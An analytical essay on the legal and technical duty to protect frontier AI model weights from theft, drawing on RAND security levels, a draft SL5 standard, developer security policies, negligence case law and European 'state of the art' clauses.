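Repeated attempts also raise the chance of theft, as RAND points out about its feasibility scores. Suppose an SL4 system stops nine out of ten OC4 operations, which would count as most. If ten independent operations targeted it, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations of this kind a year, though they have many other targets. A developer could be at SL4 and still lose its weights to an OC4 attack, so the theft alone would not prove that the developer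 had been below SL4.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts this number drastically, perhaps to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters considered this extremely useful and cheap, while opponents considered it ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential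 computing is valuable. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

The scale is therefore best supported at its lowest levels, which cover the weakest attackers. This matters because the strongest attackers do the most to make weight theft an international problem. RAND also suspects that it underestimated them, because public records cover only attacks that were discovered and disclosed. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

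RAND mostly assumes the thief is a foreign government working in secret. It warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. The host state's own agencies could be among the attackers there, and rules imposed on the company would do little to stop them.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to turn one of these levels into a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026, after months of work with frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. They thank OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic for their contributions, but say that this doesn't imply endorsement. The web edition, *SL5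 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, contains 43 controls in ten families.

The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things a company has to start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

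The threat model is RAND's OC5, an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The company decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need this protection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using the model internally than from selling access to it, so it could more easily cut the model off from the internet.

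The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets the organisation choose which. The draft highlights actions involving the protected models and their encryption keys, and for any operation on the weights it requires one of the two people to hold the highest internal clearance. NIST is developing its own overlays for AI systems and intends them to cover model weights, among other components.

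#### Networks within networks

Under the draft, a company does its protected work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network are weight enclaves, more tightly isolated areas for systems that use the weights directly, such as those that train or run the model. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. A program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it can run there. Researchers can try out new code elsewhere on the isolated network.

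The hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how much data can leave per second. At one megabyte per second, a thief who had taken over the enclave could copy one terabyte of model weights in less than 12 days. At ten kilobytes per second, the same theft would take more than three years, even if nobody noticed the intruder.

This protection depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A model that produces huge amounts of research data might reach the limit in normal use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more work inside the enclave or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They don't set an exact limit, because it depends on the model's size and how long the company wants to delay a thief.

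Each enclave must be in a single building, and the company may not connect enclaves by network. Transfers above the limit have to go on encrypted physical media, such as hand-carried drives. This might rule out training a model across several distant data centres, or at least require very different methods from today's.

#### Buildings, people and suppliers

The draft adapts its building requirements from the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle highly classified material. It requires protected areas to have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, double-door entrances that admit only authorised people, and shielding against electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. It forbids windows and wireless devices.

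The company assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's background form for security clearances, and for the top two levels the company also interviews the applicant and references. People at higher levels must report travel and foreign contacts to the company, and those at the top level accept restrictions on later employment. Only people at the top level may enter a protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

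The company scrutinizes its suppliers in a similar way, testing and inspecting hardware for tampering and fake parts, and screening incoming data for material that could corrupt its models. AI chips need their own protections, including memory that the host computer cannot read. Some current chips rely on the main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are generally not designed to resist physical attacks. New chips take years to design, so the company has to tell manufacturers what it needs long before it buys them.

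#### What the task force does not yet know

Thiergart and colleagues list several uncertainties that could change the design, including whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. Such a company can search only the sources that the law opens to private employers. US companies may get government help. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies and included help with personnel vetting.

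It is also unclear whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model. Existing methods do not work well enough against sophisticated attackers, so the draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area and invest in research. Long-distance network links may also be unable to withstand state attackers, even with several layers of encryption. In that case, companies would still have to move large files physically, and the consequences for training would remain.

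Thiergart and colleagues also ask how much assurance a company gives when it certifies its own buildings. Under the draft, the company's security chief or site security manager approves a protected area, whereas the government approves classified facilities. This seems a weak point for a state that has to show its own diligence, because the approver works for the company under inspection.

The draft describes SL5 in much more detail than RAND did, but the design is still partial, and nobody has tested the outcome it aims for. Whether a law could require something at this stage of development is a separate question.

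### Ideas are harder to guard than files

A thief can sometimes benefit from stealing algorithmic insights instead of weights. These are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the security levels to cover them. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months for language models released between 2012 and 2023. Someone who stole a new training method would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, but could use the method to train successive models.

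Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts in 2025 and identified 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier report. Six are specific to insights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing information out of an employee in conversation. The experts worried most about human intelligence and careless talk. An important idea may fit into a few sentences, so a cap on outgoing data would help little.

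The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five classes of attacker. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. At ISL2, the company mostly does this informally, by sharing sensitive research only with the relevant teams. At ISL3, it sets up formal compartments, labels documents by sensitivity and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. At ISL4 or ISL5, it may have to restrict researchers' travel and communication.

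The two scales are linked because access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that to protect its insights, a company first needs suitable protection for its weights. But the levels do not have to match, and a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

A legal duty limited to weights would not cover this second route to a dangerous model. But extending it to ideas would restrict freedom far more, because the state would be asking companies to control what people say and where they go. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a company should keep secret, and they note that spreading some of them could do good. A strict duty to protect a dangerous model's weights is easier to justify, because few people need to copy them.

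### How company standards compare

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution before it had decided whether the model required it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the security part of the standard is meant to protect weights against non-state attackers. The measures include limits on outgoing data, two-person authorisation, control over the software on staff devices, and set procedures for changing systems.

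ASL-3 is closest to RAND's SL3, which is also aimed at organised criminals and other attackers without a major state agency behind them. But Anthropic set its own criteria for ASL-3 and promised to be highly protected against *most* attackers' attempts to steal model weights, so a company that meets ASL-3 has not necessarily implemented everything RAND lists for SL3.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, uses RAND's scale. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. For the whole industry, the policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It recommends the same level once a model can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research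 teams in fields such as AI.

Anthropic says that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, because careful developers would fall behind careless ones. Its own plan at the research threshold is to fund ambitious security research and to keep and analyse full logs of its AI development. The policy is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has promised SL4.

Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological attacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. For models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic advises precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is similar to Google DeepMind's SL2 recommendation.

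Both companies name SL4 for fully automated AI research, while Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 draft mainly for that case. Anthropic wants developers at this threshold to make a strong argument that theft would not help attackers cause a catastrophe, even if top-tier states backed them. RAND claims only that SL4 will probably stop most *standard* operations by such states, and a model that could automate AI research might well attract a top-priority operation. Anthropic leaves room for security beyond SL4, because it says security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime.

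## Is it enough to protect weights as well as other developers do?

Industry custom is what firms in a trade ordinarily do, whether or not it is enough. A developer that lost its weights would probably argue that its rivals protect theirs no better. Country A, the host state in the earlier example, could argue that other governments demand no more than it does. Both arguments depend on what developers do now, and outsiders can see only part of that.

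### Current security at the leading developers

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level at which a system can probably stop organised criminals but not a serious state operation. According to Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. Mehta puts both companies below SL3, and Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at that level.

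Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). This is a fair objection, because an assessor without that access has to guess how well a system would hold up. But the guess could be wrong in either direction, since an outsider may miss a good control or a forgotten copy of the weights. On the day of the report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, which would help to settle such disputes.

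The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the general picture. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, the company designed its present protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of zero-day exploits. (A zero-day is a software flaw the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.) Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar of stopping such attackers.

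The term "sophisticated insider" covers more people than it suggests. In a May 2025 update to its policy, Anthropic defined it as an insider who has lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer who works with those systems every day would count, even with no training in espionage. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so Anthropic's exclusion of this group alone might lead an assessor to place the company just below SL3. An outside critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, also doubts that Anthropic can withstand all the attackers it does include. It argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

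The appendix lists ten controls. They include familiar ASL-3 measures, such as limits on outgoing data and two-person approval, as well as hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The public version blacks out caveats on six of them without identifying which, so readers can't tell how completely the controls apply.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks, until an outside tip alerted the company, which closed the gap within hours. Nobody took any weights. Using a model through a stolen key is much less serious than copying it, but the incident gives a little evidence that Anthropic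 can respond quickly to a breach and still be slow to notice one.

Much less is public about the other developers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes security at frontier companies in general as broadly equivalent to SL3. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, found that every policy it reviewed commits the developer to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. These are promises, and some are stronger than others. Google DeepMind recommends specific RAND levels for specific capabilities but appears not to have published the level it meets. Meta's 2025 framework promises its strongest protection only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI stated in 2025 that its security was good enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information, but offered little evidence.

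There seems to be no public assessment of how well Chinese developers protect their weights. Several release the weights of their leading models, which leaves little to steal once a model is out but doesn't show how they protect it before release. That protection may soon matter more, because Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models, as Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

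The best estimate is therefore that developers customarily protect weights at around SL3. The evidence is good for one company, but it consists of a disputed report for a second and mostly promises for the rest.

### The tugs without radios

The leading case on custom is American. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs in the area had heard weather warnings on the radio that day and taken shelter, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working receiver.

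In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tugs' owner argued that carriers had not generally adopted radios. A federal appeals court rejected this defence and held the tugs unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a suitable receiver cost little, was reasonably reliable, and could warn a captain of bad weather in time to avoid it. He accepted that the precautions common in a trade are usually reasonable. But he wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must ultimately decide what the law requires.

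Hand also gave the narrower reason that practice on the coast was uneven. Some owners had thought a radio necessary, and the court could say that they were right and the others "too slack". The trial judge had found that almost all coastal tugs had radios, mostly because captains brought their own. Hand counted only the sets that owners supplied, and found that a single line supplied them. The case is therefore a weaker example of a court overruling a settled custom than its reputation suggests, although later courts have followed its broader statement.

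Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had made a similar point for the US Supreme Court in 1903, writing that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but that the standard is reasonable prudence. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of tort law, a summary that US judges often consult, following custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is proof.

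Judges elsewhere have reasoned similarly. In a Hong Kong case that reached the Privy Council in London in 1984, a lender's solicitors paid over mortgage money in return for another solicitor's promise to send the documents later, and he ran off with the money. Nearly every solicitor in Hong Kong completed sales this way, but the judges still found the lender's solicitors negligent because the danger was foreseeable and easy to avoid. This case is closer to weight theft than the sinking of a barge is, because the loss came from a third party's crime and the defendants had only made it possible.

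Developers might ask courts for the greater deference they have traditionally given doctors, arguing that judges understand data centres no better than they understand surgery. But in *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that a judge may reject even a body of medical opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis.

Hand's narrower reason already applies to some developers. If Anthropic can limit outgoing data and require two people to approve access to weights, another frontier developer would struggle to call those measures impractical, and country A would struggle to explain why it never asked for them. Only Hand's broader statement covers measures that no developer has adopted. For those measures, the word "available" matters a good deal, because a tug owner could buy a radio cheaply, while parts of SL4 need specialised hardware.

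### When common practice is good evidence

Courts have good reason to consider custom, because people who do a job every day know which precautions work and what they cost. A judge sees only the case where something went wrong, and in hindsight almost any missing precaution looks obvious. Even RAND's experts disagreed about limiting outgoing data, so a court would be unwise to settle that question by intuition.

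The argument assumes that firms are well informed and bear the losses from their own mistakes. William Landes and Richard Posner made the second condition precise in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987). If a firm's likely victims are its customers, they can pay more for safety or buy elsewhere, so the industry's custom should come close to the right level of care over time. There is no reason to expect the custom to protect strangers adequately, because nobody bargains on their behalf.

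*The T.J. Hooper* was a fairly hard case by that test. The cargo owners had contracts to ship their coal and could have insisted on radios, which is why some scholars, notably Richard Epstein, think Hand should have given custom more weight. The hospitals in country C have no contract with the developer in country A and may never have heard of it, so the case for looking beyond custom is stronger for them than for the cargo owners.

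Developers are also less well informed than firms in an established trade. They know their own systems better than anyone, but much of what is known about the strongest attackers is secret. An industry's usual precautions improve when firms learn from accidents. Tug owners could count the barges they lost, but a developer may never find out that someone has copied its weights. No theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so the industry has had little chance to discover whether its precautions are enough.

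### The developers' own interest in security

Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights. A frontier model is very expensive to train, and its weights are among the most valuable things the company owns. A competitor that stole them could save years of research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* notes that the US Justice Department accused Huawei in 2020 of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs, and cites an FBI estimate that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. A theft could also drive away business customers and embarrass a company that advertises its caution. On this view, developers already have every reason to buy as much security as makes sense, and a regulator who demands more is probably demanding too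 much.

The argument works well for theft by a competitor, but badly for theft by those who take no customers from the developer, such as the criminals who shut down hospitals in C or a spy agency that quietly uses the model for its own hacking. In these cases, the theft mainly hurts the developer's reputation, and only if it becomes known.

Suppose a security measure costs a company $30 million a year and removes a 5 per cent yearly chance of a theft that would cost the company $400 million and outsiders $4 billion. On average, the measure saves the company $20 million a year and outsiders $200 million. A company that counts only its own losses will not buy it. The figures are invented, but a company can protect its own interests competently and still protect everyone else too little because most of the savings from better security go to outsiders.

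The gap is likely to be widest for the worst harms. A company cannot lose more than it has, but the damage from a very dangerous model could exceed that. Nauru had the same worry about a mining accident. A model also loses much of its commercial value when its successor appears, but an attacker can keep using it until defences against it catch up.

Commercial interest therefore supports much of the present custom, including most of the protection against rivals and ordinary criminals. It gives much weaker support for leaving targeted state attacks out of scope. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, similarly saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thought that they could do much more and should be required to.

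### A custom formed in a race

Competition can also keep the industry's customary level of security low. Strong security costs money and slows research, because staff need permission for things they used to do freely and cannot work with the weights wherever they like. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the Financial Times story, warned that stronger security could cost the companies dearly. If one developer adopts strong security and its rivals do not, it falls behind. Every developer might prefer that they all had SL4, but none might be willing to adopt it first.

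A custom that forms in this way is poor evidence of what careful firms think reasonable. Anthropic comes close to admitting this in its policy, which recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models reach certain capabilities but does not commit the company to adopting it alone. The recommendation shows that a developer's practice can differ from its considered view of good practice. It does not prove that present security is inadequate by Anthropic's own measure, because it is debatable whether today's models have reached those capabilities.

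Adequate protection may become harder to maintain. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Weight security in particular is expected to become harder, according to the August appendix as described by ai.rud.is. New computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security, attackers improve faster than defences, and blocking other ways to extract a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive. If customary protection stayed at SL3, it would therefore become less effective each year. The stakes are also rising. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic still has only its ASL-3 protections although it now holds an unreleased model, called Model 2 in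 the report, whose theft would be "extremely bad".

There is some evidence that AI developers can be cautious despite competition. Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company postponed a release in late November 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay. So a leading developer can accept a six-week delay, at least once. But postponing a release does little to prevent theft, because the weights are already on the company's servers. Anthropic also urged the federal government to adopt pauses in AI training, which suggests that it would rather slow down under a rule that also binds its rivals.

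Custom is still useful evidence on some points. If most security teams avoid a particular tool because it breaks their systems, a court should take that seriously. Their shared practice is much weaker evidence of how strong an attacker the whole system should withstand, because outsiders suffer much of the harm when that choice turns out wrong. If a developer falls below the custom by neglecting a precaution that its competitors can afford, neither competition nor cost is much of an excuse.

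### Can a government point to other governments?

Country A might require its developers to follow good industry practice. That would be better than no rule, but it would let the companies decide how much security A's own duty requires. If industry practice is too weak for the reasons above, a law that requires only that practice is also too weak.

A would then have to rely on the practice of other states. Custom in a negligence case is a fact about how people behave, but in international law a general practice that states accept as law is itself a source of law. A lack of practice can therefore be a good argument that no duty exists, and the United States and the United Kingdom make that argument about cyberspace. Once the duty exists, the practice of other states helps to show what it requires but does not automatically set the required level.

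Britain made a similar defence in the *Alabama* arbitration, arguing that it owed the care that governments ordinarily use in their own affairs and could reasonably be expected to use in international ones. The arbitrators instead required diligence in proportion to the risk that a failure would create for the warring parties. They also rejected the limits of Britain's own legislation as an excuse, since a government that owes diligence has to give itself the powers it needs. By the same reasoning, Country A could not defend itself by saying that its regulator had no authority to inspect developers.

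The Dutch Supreme Court dealt with the point more directly in *Urgenda* (2019), where an environmental group sued the Netherlands over its greenhouse gas emissions. The court held that a state could not escape its share of responsibility because other countries were failing to do theirs. It held the Netherlands to the wide international agreement about how far developed countries needed to cut emissions, giving more weight to what states had accepted as necessary than to what they were actually doing. The court was applying European human rights law, so the ruling does not bind anyone on model weights.

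The Seabed Chamber's concern about sponsoring states "of convenience" also suggests that matching what others do is not enough. If governments could excuse weak rules by pointing to equally weak rules elsewhere, the least demanding government would set the standard for all of them.

Comparison still has some value to A. Under Austria's test of an average "good government", a court could look at what other governments do. If many of them had studied the danger and independently adopted similar rules, that would be respectable evidence of what diligence requires. But nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the relevant comparison is between a few governments, two of which are competing to lead in AI. Their agreement on a low standard would have the same weakness as the developers' custom. C could also compare how A protects weights with how it protects its own military secrets.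 If A keeps those secrets on isolated networks and vets everyone who handles them, it knows how to guard a valuable file, although not every commercial model may need the same treatment.

Other governments' practice is likely to help C more than A. If one host state required a developer to meet SL4 and the company stayed in business, A could no longer easily argue that the requirement was unworkable. Similarly, the fact that one towing line supplied radios counted against the owners that did not.

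## How do "state of the art" clauses make the required security rise?

If a government wrote a list of measures into law, rather than letting industry custom decide how well developers guard their weights, the list would go out of date. A law that copied RAND's SL3 measures in 2024 would still require the same measures in 2030, whatever attackers had learned by then. Lawmakers often avoid this by requiring protection that reflects the "state of the art", which means the most advanced measures that are available and proven. The wording of the law stays the same, but it refers to whatever measures fit that description when someone applies it, so a company could have to use a defence that nobody had invented when the law was passed.

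The Seabed Chamber said that measures diligent enough at one time may later become inadequate because of new knowledge. A state of the art clause is one way for country A to build that idea into its own law.

### Three European clauses

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk" (GDPR.eu, *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing*). When choosing security measures, they must consider "the state of the art", what the measures cost, what they do with the data and why, and how likely and how severe the risks to people's rights and freedoms are.

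The state of the art is therefore only one of the things an organisation weighs. A dentist with a few hundred patient records does not have to buy the best protection on the market. The reference to cost can also make the duty stricter over time. An organisation that left out a useful measure in 2024 because it was too expensive loses that reason if the measure is cheap in 2027.

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) sets cybersecurity rules for important sectors. Under *Article 21 Cybersecurity risk-management measures*, member states must ensure that the companies the directive covers take "appropriate and proportionate" measures. This resembles the "responsibility to ensure" in the Seabed opinion, because the government has to make private companies take care. As under the GDPR, the measures must reflect the state of the art, the cost and the risk, but they must also reflect relevant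 European and international standards "where applicable".

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU to provide a level of cybersecurity that suits the risks. The act uses the phrase "state of the art" more narrowly, in an annex that gives encryption by state of the art mechanisms as an example of a way to protect data. The annex does not list cost as a separate factor, so a manufacturer has less room to argue that it could not afford adequate security.

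These laws are more useful as templates for drafting than as existing protection for weights. Most of what a thief wants from a weight file is not personal data, and an unreleased model on a company's own servers is not a product on the market. NIS2 comes closest to protecting weights because it covers the cloud and data centre providers that developers often rent from.

If country A borrowed the GDPR's wording, its law would have to specify whose risk counts. The GDPR measures risk to the people whose data an organisation holds, not to the organisation's profits. A law on weights would similarly need to count risk to outsiders, such as the hospitals in country C.

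### Three German formulas

German statutes can use one of three general formulas to set how demanding a technical requirement is. The *Handbuch der Rechtsförmlichkeit* (2024), the German justice ministry's guide to drafting laws, recommends these formulas because detailed technical rules would overload a statute and need constant amendment. It advises drafters to choose between them according to how dangerous the activity is and how well people can control it.

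| Formula | What it refers to | When drafters use it |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Methods that the people in the field mostly consider suitable and that have generally proved themselves in practice | The hazard is fairly small, or long experience has shown how to control it |
| State of the art | Advanced methods that leading experts mostly expect to achieve the law's aim, and that have worked in practice or, if possible, in trials | The hazard calls for more than accepted practice |
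| State of science and technology | The most advanced methods that leading experts consider necessary in light of the latest defensible scientific findings | The hazard is very high |

The lowest formula is close to industry custom and shares its main weakness. If most developers protect their weights at around SL3, a regulator will probably find that SL3 is what practitioners generally accept. Under the middle formula, a regulator can rely on a method that only one or two developers use, as long as leading experts trust it and it works.

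The ministry treats "best available techniques", a phrase common in EU law, as another name for the middle formula. *SMART* (2022), a paper on judging how mature a security technology is, reports a slightly different view among legal scholars, who see best available techniques as the minimum for the state of the art. It adds that the state of the art depends partly on each operator's means. The law might therefore require less security from a small company than from a rich one, but this would not lower the requirement for most frontier developers.

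It can be hard to tell which level a new measure has reached. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE says it ran the process on an Nvidia AI chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public version comes with 91 tests, but they use synthetic evidence and check the system's logic, not the hardware. The system also cannot tell an authorised key from one an attacker has extracted from a chip.

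This is clearly not a generally accepted rule. It might qualify as state of the art based on OPAQUE's own trials, though a court would be wise to wait for an independent one. The underlying technique, confidential computing, has a stronger claim. RAND's experts overwhelmingly valued it in 2024, when it was not yet ready for production, and the leaders surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked its use among the four most important tasks in the field. A regulator could reasonably start to expect it as a defence against remote attackers. It would be less reliable against attackers who can tamper with the chips, because physical attacks on those chips are well documented.

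### The reactor at Kalkar

The leading decision on the three formulas is about nuclear power. In December 1972 the German authorities granted a first partial permit to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium, at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. This is the highest of the three formulas. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

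The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It reasoned that fixed safety rules, even if someone could write them, would hold back both technical progress and safety. The open wording gave citizens a "dynamic protection" of their fundamental rights, because the required precautions would improve along with knowledge. Comparing the three formulas, the court noted that an authority applying the lowest only has to find out what most practitioners think, but that their opinion lags behind technology. The middle formula avoids this lag but makes it harder for authorities and courts to establish the facts.

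Under the highest formula, the applicant must take the precautions that the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. The Court held that the authority must refuse the licence if such a precaution is not yet technically feasible. *SMART* likewise describes the highest formula as applying whether or not the technology is feasible and available.

According to *Constitution and Laws*, the German environment ministry's (BMUV) account of nuclear law, an authority may grant a licence only if it can practically rule out harm to life, health and property. The Court did not demand absolute safety, and citizens have to accept the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of human knowledge. The Court also held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm becomes more serious, much as the Seabed Chamber required more care for riskier activities.

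The choice of formula could make a large difference for model weights. Suppose experts agreed that a planned model could help someone kill many people and that only SL5 would protect it adequately, but nobody could yet achieve SL5. A clause like the GDPR's would let the developer train the model with the best protection reasonably available, while the Kalkar formula would require it to wait until SL5 was achievable.

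The comparison has limits. The Court was interpreting a formula that parliament had chosen, and it left parliament free to choose another. Scientists can also predict a reactor's behaviour much better than a foreign intelligence service's. But nuclear law also deals with attackers. BMUV notes that a licence depends on the necessary protection against interference by third parties, so German authorities have long had to decide how strong an intruder a private operator should be able to stop.

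### Who decides that the state of the art has moved?

When parliament uses an open clause, it leaves others to work out what the clause requires. The Constitutional Court said that authorities, and judges if there is a dispute, must give such terms specific content. The state of the art usually changes without an announcement. A measure appears in guidance, then in more detailed rules, and eventually a company that hasn't adopted it has to explain why.

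ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, links "state of the art" in the GDPR to the most recent stage of technological development. It warns that organisations cannot comply by completing a fixed checklist, because the right measures depend on the context and the actual risks. Agencies can update such guidance quickly, but companies can dispute how far it binds them.

Implementing rules are firmer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets technical requirements under the NIS2 directive for cloud services, data centres, search engines and several other kinds of provider. It does not list frontier developers, but one that sells access to its models online might count as a cloud provider. The European Commission can revise these requirements without reopening the directive.

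TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, publishes a handbook that rates protective measures by how widely experts recognise them and how well they have proved themselves in practice. Both criteria help to place a measure among the three formulas. Private documents can fall behind, however. Hübner (2011), in *Wie wirken Standards und Normen im Recht?*, quotes Germany's highest civil court, which described standards from DIN, the national standards body, as recommendations that may reflect the accepted rules of technology or lag behind them. He adds that a German statute may not bind people to whatever a private body decides in future, because the legislature must settle the essentials itself.

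German workplace law combines private expertise with public control. As the Bundesministerium der Justiz explains, an expert committee identifies the rules that reflect the state of the art, and the labour ministry can then publish them. Employers who follow the rules are legally presumed to have complied only once the ministry has published them. Country A could set up a similar committee for weight security and have it meet more often, perhaps every few months.

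It would need to choose the members carefully, because many of the people who know most about protecting weights also sell security services. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that the security company Irregular, whose staff helped design the study, sells the kinds of testing and auditing it recommends. The study went through independent peer review for this reason. The recommendations may well be right, but a regulator should not rely on one group of suppliers to tell it what every developer must buy.

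Judges make the final decision, but they may defer heavily to regulators. In disputes about protecting nuclear sites against attack, German courts have largely let the licensing authority choose which attack scenarios to consider. The courts check whether the authority gathered enough data and took account of the science at the time of its decision. A similar approach seems sensible for model weights, since judges are poorly placed to estimate what a state hacking team can do.

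### What AI has changed since 2024

AI has made it much faster to find flaws in software. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but if that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number they exploit also doubles.

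Some of the measures RAND listed in 2024 probably protect less than they did then. "Fairly regular" software updates, part of SL1, made sense when skilled people needed weeks to turn a newly published flaw into an attack. Outside security reviews, which RAND adds at SL2, provide less assurance if attackers can search for new flaws every day between reviews. To keep up, a company would have to test its systems continuously, probably with AI, and fix serious flaws within days.

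RAND's attacker classes may need revision too. If AI tools do work that once needed a much larger team, an OC3 operation can mount a stronger attack on the same budget. A review could start with the eight attack methods that RAND's experts judged to be beyond OC3 groups in 2024. Anthropic's decision not to guard against states that use novel chains of zero-day flaws also becomes harder to justify if criminals can find such chains with AI.

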